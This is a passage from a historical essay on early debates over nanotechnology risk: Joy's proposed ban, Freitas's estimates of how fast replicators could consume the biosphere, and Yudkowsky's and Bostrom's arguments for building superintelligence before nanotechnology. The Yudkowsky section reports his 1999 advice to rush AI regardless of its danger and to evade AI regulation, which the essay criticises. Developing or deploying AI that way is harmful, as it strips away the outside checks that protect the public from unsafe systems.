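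The Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss its guidelines at a workshop that May. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance so that they would bear some of the cost of the risks they took. Jacobstein incorporated feedback from the discussion into the next version of the guidelines.

Others rejected relinquishment outright. Freitas and Merkle argued that it would make the world more dangerous, because attempts to block the research would fail and mostly hold back responsible groups working on defences. Jacobstein added that governments can partly control nuclear weapons by restricting access to fissile material, but mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is available everywhere. He also pointed out that the ban on biological weapons had been violated on a massive scale from the beginning.

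These are good arguments against expecting a ban to last for ever, but weaker ones against delay. Jacobstein himself accepted that international cooperation had limited the spread of nuclear weapons for several decades, and a few extra decades could greatly help people prepare for a dangerous technology. Delay would do harm if it stopped only the people building defences, so whether it helps depends largely on who is doing the research and how close they are to succeeding.

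Relinquishment is also hard to time. If assemblers were a century away, an early ban would sacrifice useful medicine and materials long before it prevented any disaster. But a ban on knowledge has to begin before anyone has it. Joy's twenty-year estimate made the danger seem close enough to justify the sacrifice, with enough time left for a ban to work.

### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

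The debate that Joy started included few numbers. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to estimate how quickly replicators could eat the living world, a process he called "global ecophagy", and whether anybody would notice in time.

He first calculated the speed without any obstacles. He estimated that the smallest replicator able to live on natural matter would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23% is carbon, so carbon-based replicators could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms. With continuous exponential growth, the time needed is the copying time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the final mass divided by the starting mass:

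100 seconds × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 7,600 seconds

That is a little over two hours. Freitas then considered what would slow the process. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres per second would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at ten thousand evenly spaced sites, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack. Shortages of certain elements would also slow copying. Existing designs used far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make it up to 41 times slower, although designers might find substitutes for some scarce elements.

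#### The heat limit

Heat turned out to be the most important limit. Building a kilogram of replicators from living matter would, on Freitas's main assumption, release about 100 megajoules. The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. He therefore calculated the shortest time in which the last doubling could happen without pushing the surface above a chosen temperature *T*:

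*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *S*)

*E* is the heat released during the last doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and *S* is the heat arriving from the Sun. At 285 kelvin, about 4°C above the starting temperature in his model, the Earth radiates roughly 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun. Dividing *E*, about 5 × 10^23 joules, by this difference gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months.

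| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 285 kelvin (12°C) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 300 kelvin (27°C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 kelvin (100°C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that replicators which warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, and that the heat from faster ones would make them detectable sooner. The 20 months covers only the last doubling. By his rule, the whole heat-limited phase takes about twice as long, so defenders would have over three years to respond.

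The last column of the table shows how much depends on efficiency. Drexler had calculated that manufacturing might in theory release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make everything a thousand times faster. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that could do this, and that even after billions of years of evolution, living things use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. His reassurance therefore applies best to early, inefficient machines.

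#### Harder cases

Freitas also considered replicators that do not begin by eating plants and animals. Some might grow on methane under the sea floor, and others on bare rock. He thought monitoring could catch both early. Airborne replicators powered by sunlight would leave much less time. In 1.85 days they could reach 1% of the number needed to blot out the Sun, and they could reach the full number about three and a half hours later.

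His proposed defence was an enormous net carried by non-replicating machines. They would be launched from a million sites, with 88 kilograms at each. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, longer than the three and a half hours of warning. Freitas still thought the defenders could win, because the replicators would by then be shading one another and could no longer multiply exponentially. The replicators would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. More sensitive dust monitors might also detect them earlier.

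A deliberate attacker could let replicators multiply in secret and then switch them all from copying to killing. Freitas thought that defenders had several advantages during the first stage, since they could stockpile machines in advance and destroying a machine takes less effort than building one. Once the killing began, only the stockpile would remain fully useful. He described a system for catching such an attack early by inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. It would need about 10^21 microscopic monitors, with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres, and 10 gigawatts of power. Others in the circle feared this kind of surveillance.

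Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own. He also recommended continuous satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. The moratorium was much narrower than Joy's proposal, since it did not cover computer simulations or the rest of nanotechnology.

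Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to the Extropians' email list, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but raised several concerns. Another reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, made the more damaging objection that even if every detail of Freitas's paper was right, it did not show that there was a safe path to nanotechnology. The reply predicted that the first military uses of nanotechnology would be better jet fighters, followed by nuclear weapons produced in huge quantities, and that people would have to survive those before anybody could attack the biosphere.

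The calculations hold whenever nanotechnology arrives, because the limits set by heat and sunlight do not change. Satellite monitoring could also have begun at once, since Freitas proposed extending systems that were already observing climate and land use. The nets and cell monitors could not be built without the technology they were meant to defend against.

Freitas continued this work with the Lifeboat Foundation. In 2006 he and Michael Vassar wrote its NanoShield proposal, one of a series of planned "shields" against threats including engineered diseases and asteroids. Like his earlier paper, NanoShield combined near-term and long-term measures. Governments could adopt rules and begin monitoring early, but only an advanced nanotechnology industry could build the defensive machines.

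### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

At the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which opened in December 2002, Phoenix drew up a list of thirty essential studies. The first was meant to determine whether mechanically guided chemistry could support manufacturing. Later studies would cover the cost and speed of a development programme, which countries might run one, the effects on war and trade, and which policies might help. The center wanted other organisations to carry out these studies quickly, because it expected little warning before the first nanofactory.

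In an early policy proposal, Treder and Phoenix called for a single development programme under international administration. The programme would finish before any rival and then distribute nanofactories widely, with built-in restrictions on what people could make. They feared that competing programmes would lead to an arms race, that withholding the finished technology would prolong poverty and encourage a black market, and that releasing it without restrictions would let anybody make weapons. But enforcing the plan would require a very powerful authority, and they counted worldwide oppressive government among the dangers.

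By 2014 Phoenix had changed his mind about the safest route, and he told GiveWell that he preferred gradual, public development by hobbyists and academics to a secret government project. Public development would have no military component, would give society time to adjust, and would make it less likely that one country got far ahead. A single fast programme looks most attractive to people who think somebody is about to succeed anyway, but they can consider a slower route if they have decades.

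#### Did the center plan for late arrival?

In 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology brought together more than fifty people from six continents to write scenarios about the arrival of nanofactories. They produced eight over several months of online workshops. Their only fixed guideline was to expect the technology by 2022 at the latest. *Nano Tomorrows*, the introduction to the series, explains that a policy that looks strong in one scenario may be dangerous in another, so planners should look for policies that work in several.

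The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis* is written as a government report from August 2019, during an international struggle over nanofactories. Its fictional commissioners conclude that small organisations and futurists had correctly described the likely effects years earlier, and that political leaders "simply chose not to listen". They also blame a five-year gap in government funding for the United States falling behind.

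In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *A Goal Postponed*, molecular manufacturing is delayed. Laboratories get steadily better at building precise structures from silicon and DNA, but each success leads to profitable sensors and electronics, and interest in the original goal declines. Officials start using "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" for what laboratories can already do, then declare both a success. A small group continues to work on a diamond nanofactory, but delays reduce its funding, which causes further delays.

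In 2022 the group announces a complete blueprint and says it needs only a few more years. A few observers revive the old fears about economic and political collapse. Most people respond, "We've heard it all before, and we'll believe it when we see it."

This was a perceptive account of how a goal can slip and how an early warning can lose its audience, but it did little to plan for late arrival. The delay extends only a few years past the center's limit, and the story ends with the danger close again. It contains no advice on keeping a warning credible for thirty years, or on what an organisation like the center should do in the meantime. None of the other scenarios could cover a later arrival without breaking the 2022 guideline. The center could compare policies across countries and kinds of crisis, but it had no way to find out which policies would still make sense if nanofactories were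 fifty years away.

In 2008 Phoenix and Treder brought their case to a wider academic audience in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, they wrote that some form of international regulation might be necessary. They also said further studies were urgently needed, because a major variable was how long the technology would take to develop, and nobody yet knew. The studies at the top of Phoenix's list, on whether the chemistry worked and what a programme would cost, could have reduced that uncertainty however far away nanofactories were, but an international authority to run them would have had nothing to administer until somebody built one.

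## The argument for building AI before nanotechnology, 1997–2002

Most people who worried about nanotechnology tried to make it safer, but Yudkowsky thought they would fail. He argued that humanity's best hope was to build a superhuman AI before anyone built an assembler, and he wanted programmers to finish it by about 2010. He developed the argument in messages to the Extropians' list in 1999 and in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he released on 1 January 2000. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In 2002, Bostrom published a more cautious version of the argument that did not rely on a deadline.

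### An old plan with a new reason

Yudkowsky already wanted to build AI when he began to worry about nanotechnology. In his autobiographical essay *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he described growing up believing that people who warned about new technologies were usually wrong and often did harm by delaying them.

He dated his first doubts to 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts were debating whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Some expected defence to be easy and spoke of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He saw little hope of securing programmable matter, since people could not even secure computer networks, where they could observe and control every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life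 from Earth might not survive.

He decided that people had to develop AI at full speed so that it arrived before nanotechnology. This was what he had been "originally planning to do", but he now had a different reason. The Singularity Institute set out from the start to build a seed AI before nanotechnology arrived, so it never switched from nanotechnology to AI.

He wrote the essay about ten years after the events, to illustrate how people keep their conclusions when their reasons change, and that purpose may have led him to make the story neater. But the story fits what he wrote at the time. In March 1999 he said that, from an altruistic perspective, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years, but that he was in a hurry because humanity might destroy itself first.

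He had therefore settled on AI before he compared it with other responses to nanotechnology, though this does not make the argument wrong.

### Why he rejected defence and delay

In his January 1999 message *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but thought replicators designed as weapons would always defeat them. He also expected deterrence to fail. He thought nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use. A nuclear power that felt threatened by them might attack before it lost its advantage.

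That August, Yudkowsky (1999) guessed how quickly various inventions would follow nanotechnology in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer.

| Development | Time after nanotechnology arrives |
|---|---|
| Replicators for military attack | 3 months |
| Spacecraft | 6 months |
| Active shields against grey goo | 1 year |
| A working lunar colony | 2 years |
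| Uploading | 4 years |
| Shields against military replicators | Never |

On this timetable, the weapons would exist before anyone could leave the planet, and nine months before there were even shields against accidents. He gave no calculations to support the figures.

He illustrated the politics with Zyvex, a Texas company founded in 1997 to build assemblers. If Zyvex succeeded, he argued, either the US government would confiscate the technology or the company would have to hide it until it could fight the government and win. He thought a government monopoly would end in a dictatorship or a war, which might begin with a pre-emptive nuclear strike by another country that had learned the secret.

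In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had trouble picturing the descent into war. He had not found an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage or how long the software would take. He was still confident that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened.

Yudkowsky did not try to slow nanotechnology down. He thought he could influence only the researchers closest to his own circle, who were "probably the best of all evils", and that stopping them would leave the work to others. In *The next 100 months*, an October 1999 message, he argued that AI and nanotechnology would both keep getting easier until a single person could build either.

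He also assumed that delay could not bring lasting safety. In *Singularitarians*, a message of April 1999, he wrote that eventually either the Singularity would happen or someone would destroy the planet, and that no other stable state was realistic. If so, every year of waiting adds some danger. As with Joy's ban, though, a temporary delay could still be useful, in this case by giving people time to learn how to build AI safely.

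### What the 30% figure covered

Yudkowsky's bleakest estimate was that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He wrote this in a March 1999 message, which den Otter, another member of the list, quoted in his reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky followed the estimate with two pairs of dates.

| Event | Earliest or most optimistic date | Most realistic date |
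|---|---|---|
| Seed AI surpasses humans | 2006, for his own planned project, Elisson | 2020 |
| War fought with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |

The 30% is an upper limit on humanity's overall chance of "making it", which in context means surviving long enough to create the Singularity. He did not say whether it also meant surviving what came afterwards. The danger he named was nanotechnological war, but he did not attribute the other 70% to nanotechnology alone.

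He also gave no probability for the years 2003 and 2015. Boys Who Cried AI says he forecast a better than 70% chance of nanotechnology between those years, which may be a garbled version of this message.

The urgency is easier to understand from the dates than from the percentage. On the realistic dates, war would come at least five years before AI. If Elisson met its most optimistic date, AI could arrive several years before the war, unless the war came unusually early. Yudkowsky concluded that people had a chance if they hurried, and that they could not be particular about what kind of superhuman intelligence they got.

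### How he set the 2010 deadline

In an appendix to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky estimated when each important technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He called this "CRNS time", for "Current Rate No Singularity".

For nanotechnology he started with the date of 2015 that Drexler had given *Wired*. After allowing for other experts' guesses and recent progress, he put the chance of nanotechnology at:

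- 50% by 2012
- 65% between 2007 and 2015
- 95% between 2002 and 2020

He then moved the 50% point to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large announced investments. Both were weak evidence that assemblers were close.

He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 and uploading in 2040. Uploading was too far behind to catch up, but he thought AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. Devices for enhancing human intelligence might also arrive by 2020, but developing them would require a hospital and brain-imaging equipment, whereas programmers could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers. He chose AI largely because it was the only technology that seemed able to arrive before nanotechnology.

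By his estimates, nanotechnology had about a 97% chance of arriving by 2020, if the 5% outside his widest range is split evenly between early and late dates. An AI that arrived in 2020, its expected date, would therefore almost certainly come after nanotechnology. Given his revised midpoint, finishing the AI in 2010 would raise its chance of coming first only to about even, which helps to explain why he preferred 2005.

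Yudkowsky wrote in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, the message announcing the document, that even the 2010 date depended on a prompt start. He originally wanted volunteers to write the core software openly, as they had with Linux, and companies to build an industry around it. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team might do the work with fewer resources.

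In his section on what to do if nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline looked increasingly like 2005. He conceded that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. But if both arrived ten years late, nanotechnology would still come first and the case for rushing AI would still hold. The case weakens if nanotechnology is delayed and AI is not.

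### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. His first priority in that case was to keep some people alive, most likely on a space station. The station would have to sustain them indefinitely, support a growing population, be ready before military nanotechnology and stay out of the line of fire. He proposed designing it in advance to shorten the wait once assemblers existed, and thought that even funding a paper on its requirements would help. On his timetable, however, military replicators would be ready three months before spacecraft.

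He thought the most effective preparation was a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it in advance and run it once nanotechnology supplied much more powerful computers. The program would search through vast numbers of possibilities to make up for its lack of intelligence, and might improve itself to human level. He expected such computers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, so superhuman AI might follow quickly. But the programmers could not test the program at full scale beforehand, and they would be starting it during an international emergency.

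His other ideas seemed less promising even to him:

- Doctors could attach tiny devices to neurons to increase a person's intelligence. He conceded that machines able to work inside the body would probably arrive after nanotechnological weapons.
- People could use brain imaging to learn to notice their own rationalisations, which might make them harder to corrupt. A desperate government might then trust them with the technology, though he called this "a fringe probability".
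- If fear of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, survivors would face the same race again ten to fifty years later. He suggested storing knowledge of AI and computing where it would survive, perhaps in Australia, to give AI a better chance the next time.

Several of these fallbacks were also ways of getting to AI.

### Whether AI would be any safer

Den Otter objected that Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong technology. He described nanotechnology as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and thought a superintelligence would be far more dangerous. He wanted to move to Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, since any other superintelligence would have him at its mercy.

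Yudkowsky replied the same day that the Mars plan had almost no chance of working. He also thought den Otter had almost no chance of becoming the only superintelligence, because everyone else with the same ambition would try to stop him. He argued that replicators would certainly not decide to spare anyone, whereas a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent. He concluded that people should build one as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

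That conclusion makes sense only if working more slowly would not make the AI safer, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed. In *The next 100 months*, he replied to Xiaoguang Li, who thought humanity would almost certainly be insignificant to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he did not know the odds of surviving the Singularity but would not put them below 10% or above 60%, which implies a risk from AI of between 40% and 90%.

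He still favoured speed because he did not think effort would change those odds much. He argued that if benevolent superintelligence was possible, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating it, not because people had overcome resistance through heroic effort.

In August 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that perhaps he did not worry enough about people misusing AI. He had criticised Zyvex for being naive about military applications, and wondered whether he was "being just as stupid" himself. He suggested that any technology capable of saving the world might be capable of destroying it two years earlier. He hoped that a self-improving AI would pass from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to misuse it.

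By 2004 he had changed his mind about the central assumption, writing to another email list that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. If a superintelligence is not benevolent by default, its safety depends on how well people design it, and rushing the design could do serious harm. The Singularity Institute's later turn to AI safety followed from this change.

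Other measures in the *Plan* could have added to the risk. Yudkowsky advised supporters to resist AI regulation and to evade it if it passed, and he was prepared to move the project to Australia or China. These measures would have saved time but removed outside checks on the builders.

### Bostrom's ordering argument

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, also put nanotechnology above AI as a danger. He ranked the ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability:

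1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. accidental grey goo

Several less likely dangers followed. He offered the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25%.

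Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom expected weapons to come before defences. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide system for stopping one, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. During that time, people would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, and Bostrom, like Joy, thought it could be harder to control than nuclear weapons.

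Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology because it could help reduce nanotechnology's risks, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. A superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period of vulnerability by speeding up work on nanotechnology. He allowed a possible exception if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than by programming an AI, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

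Bostrom's case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology does not depend on nanotechnology being close, since superintelligence could be the better technology to have first whether nanotechnology was ten years away or a hundred. But how much is worth doing to secure that order does depend on the date. If nanotechnology is a century away, superintelligence may well come first without any special effort.

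He also wrote that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence whatever happened. That is a good reason not to count on avoiding the dangers, but a weaker reason to face them early, because they will be smaller later if researchers gradually learn how to give an AI suitable goals.

#### Differential technological development

Bostrom was applying a broader principle, which he named differential technological development. He thought that nobody could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies developed and perhaps the order in which they arrived. They should try to speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that protect against other technologies, and slow down dangerous ones. In biology, for example, they might fund vaccines and diagnostic tests and try to delay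 biological weapons.

The principle offers an alternative to both stopping research altogether, as Joy had proposed for some fields, and letting everything proceed at its own pace. It is harder to apply when the same technology is both protective and dangerous. Superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list of threats, but he also recommended it as a defence against the first. Whether to accelerate it depends on how much danger the haste would add and how likely the other threat is to arrive before superintelligence does.

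### When rushing helps and when it does harm

To model this trade-off simply, suppose people will eventually build both technologies. Let *a* be the probability that AI destroys humanity, *n* the probability that nanotechnology does so if it comes first, and *q* the probability that nanotechnology comes first. Following a simplified form of Bostrom's argument, assume that a superintelligence that spares humanity also removes the danger from nanotechnology, and that nanotechnology does not make AI safer.

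If AI comes first, humanity only has to survive AI. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. The overall chance of survival is therefore:

Survival = (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *q*(1 − *n*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *qn*)

Suppose that *n* is 0.5, and that rushing halves *q* but raises *a* from 0.2 to 0.3 because the builders have less time to make the AI safe. These numbers are made up for illustration.

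| Chance that nanotechnology comes first without a rush (*q*) | Survival without a rush | Survival with a rush |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

If *q* starts at 0.8, rushing raises the chance of survival from 0.48 to 0.56, but if *q* starts at 0.1, rushing lowers that chance from 0.76 to 0.68. With these numbers, rushing helps only if *q* starts above about 0.44.

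Someone who expects nanotechnology in 2010 and AI in 2020 will think *q* is high and may reasonably want to rush AI. But if nanotechnology is in fact many decades away, *q* is low and rushing makes extinction more likely. A wrong date can therefore reverse the advice, even if the forecaster is right about how dangerous both technologies are. In this example, if *q* is 0.1, rushing lowers the chance of survival from 0.72 to 0.67, even if nanotechnology would certainly kill everyone.

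The model also shows why Yudkowsky could recommend speed without knowing how dangerous AI was. If rushing leaves *a* unchanged, anything that lowers *q* improves the odds, whether *a* is 0.4 or 0.9. If rushing makes AI more dangerous, the date determines how much extra danger is worth accepting. In the example, when *q* starts at 0.8, rushing improves the odds unless it raises *a* above 0.4. When *q* starts at 0.1, raising *a* from 0.2 to just over 0.22 is enough to cancel the benefit.

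Slowing nanotechnology could improve the chance of survival more than rushing AI, if anyone could manage it. If slowing it cut *q* from 0.8 to 0.4 and left *a* at 0.2, the chance of survival would rise to 0.64. Yudkowsky ruled out this approach because he did not think he could stop the people most likely to misuse the technology.

Yudkowsky described a similar calculation in the *Plan*. For each action, a planner multiplies the probability of every possible future by its value and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. He said he had never done the arithmetic, because getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough to give clear advice. Accuracy to within a factor of ten is not enough in the example above, where values of *q* that differ by a factor of eight lead to opposite conclusions.

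He also warned planners not to rely on this method if small changes in their assumptions would change the advice. His own advice would have passed that test. Even if he had moved his original midpoint for nanotechnology from 2012 to 2017, nanotechnology would still have been more likely than not to arrive before an AI expected in 2020. But he had given nanotechnology only a few per cent chance of arriving after 2020, so he would not have found the case in which rushing does harm by making small changes to his forecast.

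## Why the technology did not arrive, 2001–2026

Drexler thought nanofactories would follow once somebody organised the engineering properly, while his critics thought the chemistry would fail or take far longer than he supposed. For years neither side could prove its point by experiment, because hardly anyone was trying to build things by pressing reactive molecules into place. A Canadian company began trying this in the late 2010s. Its results from 2025 and 2026 weaken some of the old objections, but they also show how far away a nanofactory still is.

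### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He campaigned for federal spending on nanotechnology and said reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in the field. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work.

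When two molecules react, the bonds around the reaction site all influence one another. Smalley concluded that an assembler would need a separate manipulator for every atom near the site, all working at once. But the manipulators would also be made of atoms, and so many would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. He called this the fat fingers problem. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that the atoms at the end of a manipulator would bond to whatever they were carrying, so the manipulator often could not release it in the right place.

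Drexler and seven colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied that many reactions need only two reactants, so a machine could fix one to a surface and carry the other on the end of a single tool. They accepted that stickiness would affect some reactions but saw no reason why it should affect all of them. They added that ribosomes build proteins in every living cell despite both supposed problems.

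*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the last round of the dispute, four letters in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a design that nobody had proposed. He said he had always meant to position reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need fingers to hold them.

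Smalley then changed his argument. He agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but argued that such molecules work in water and cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Mechanosynthesis, which he also called machine-phase chemistry, would avoid most unwanted reactions by keeping potential reactants apart. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the tool, the position or the surrounding atoms, or choose something else to build.

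In his final letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that a machine could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

### Why observers did not think the exchange settled it

Smalley's finger objections did not fit Drexler's design, and his claim that controlled synthesis needs water was too broad. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse that claim. Manufacturers already grew diamond films and semiconductor crystals from hot gases, but they did not choose where each atom went, so this did not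 show that Drexler's method would work.

The remaining question was the length of Smalley's list, and neither man had the experiments to measure it. Drexler relied on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how often reactions go wrong. Steven Edwards complained in his book *The Nanotech Pioneers* that Drexler had not specified an assembler closely enough for anyone to judge it. Drexler had said that a manipulator arm would contain four million atoms, but not which atoms or how anyone would put them together.

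The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the twelve years since he published his technical work. This would be stronger evidence if many scientists had tried, but Open Philanthropy later found that few nanoscientists knew the work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive summary of the criticisms. None of the experts it interviewed, including at least two sceptics, suggested that the exchange with Smalley had been conclusive.

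### Jones and Moriarty

One of those sceptics was Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004). He accepted that molecular machines were possible, since living cells are full of them, but argued that Drexler had copied the wrong kind of machine. Gears, bearings and conveyor belts work well at the scale of a workshop. At the scale of a few nanometres, heat keeps every part shaking and surfaces that touch tend to stick, and a rigid machine has to resist both effects constantly. Cells use them instead. Their proteins fold and assemble themselves because random motion brings the parts together and stickiness holds them there.

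Drexler proposed making the parts stiff to limit the shaking. Jones's concern about surfaces is harder to resolve in theory. Atoms at the surface of a crystal lack neighbours on one side, which leaves some of their bonds with nothing to attach to. These atoms may therefore shift into a new pattern, which physicists call a reconstruction. In a gear a few nanometres wide, a large share of the atoms lie at or near the surface, so the gear might not keep the shape its designer drew. Designers can cap the loose bonds with hydrogen or other atoms, but someone still has to check that each part is stable and that a tool can reach the necessary places while building it.

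Jones also doubted Drexler's route from soft machines, made of protein or DNA, to hard ones. He told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning microscopes, was by contrast more hopeful about working directly with hard materials. But he rejected the idea that large objects could be built atom by atom from any material, and expected the method to suit only a limited range. Drexler also planned to use a limited range of materials, so part of the disagreement may have been about wording.

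These objections are less damaging to Drexler's case than Smalley's were. They imply that some molecular manufacturing may be possible, with unknown limits, after long, difficult laboratory work. They give good reason to doubt a forecast of nanofactories within ten years, but much less reason to doubt one for the next century.

### Two official reviews

Governments and academies looked at the question twice, both times briefly. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology as a whole. They reported seeing "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed research, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry.

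Only two pages of the British report dealt with the subject. As Open Philanthropy pointed out, they cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, the Harvard chemist. They described a device that could make any object, which is closer to a careless reading of *Engines of Creation* than to the factory in *Nanosystems*. The remark about scientific interest was fair evidence that nobody was about to build a nanofactory, but the report did not examine whether building one was possible.

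The US National Academies devoted four pages to the question in 2006, in a review of the federal nanotechnology programme requested by Congress. The committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but found them hard to assess because they belonged neither to ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, nor to ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It declined to rely on them, concluding that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

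Those quantities determine how quickly a nanofactory could copy itself. A factory that made one mistake in a thousand operations, or worked a million times more slowly than Drexler calculated, might be physically possible but pose no threat. The committee recommended funding experiments that would link the abstract models to results researchers could demonstrate.

### How nanotechnology got the money

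The US National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget roughly doubled between the president's request for 2003 and 2015, when it passed $1.5 billion, but according to Open Philanthropy the initiative still had no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing.

The initiative could grow in this way because it defined nanotechnology so broadly that chemists, materials scientists and electronics researchers could apply for money to continue work they already had good reasons to do. Some of that work improved control over small structures, but its sponsors wanted results in medicine, computing or materials within a few years. APM could therefore go without a programme even if nobody decided against it.

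Some politicians may have thought they were funding molecular manufacturing. The New Atlantis wrote that lawmakers had this in mind, not stain-resistant trousers, when they discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology. Leading scientists had a reason to keep their distance from Drexler. Smalley believed that talk of runaway replicators threatened public support for the whole field. Drexler replied that the dangers made research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that false assurances of impossibility would eventually cause a backlash.

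J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who had signed the 2001 reply to Smalley, argued in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established researchers had taken the name "nanotechnology" and the funding, then protected both by discrediting the original idea.

### Hard science or a missing programme

Drexler and Hall blamed the way people organised research. Drexler wrote in 2003 that a collection of uncoordinated science projects could not produce a nanofactory, because somebody has to design the parts to work together. More than a decade later, he told Open Philanthropy that disagreement over feasibility was still holding up progress.

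Jones thought the main obstacle was the science rather than a lack of money, though he granted that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. He noted that people had invested in work like that of Don Eigler, who had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms. He also denied that researchers had neglected Drexler's ideas. Nanoscientists seldom cited *Nanosystems*, but their experiments on friction, surfaces and single molecules tested many of its assumptions.

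Slow progress between 1992 and 2015 fits both accounts equally well. If nobody runs the programme, a forecaster cannot tell a hard problem from a neglected one. Several kinds of evidence could separate the two:

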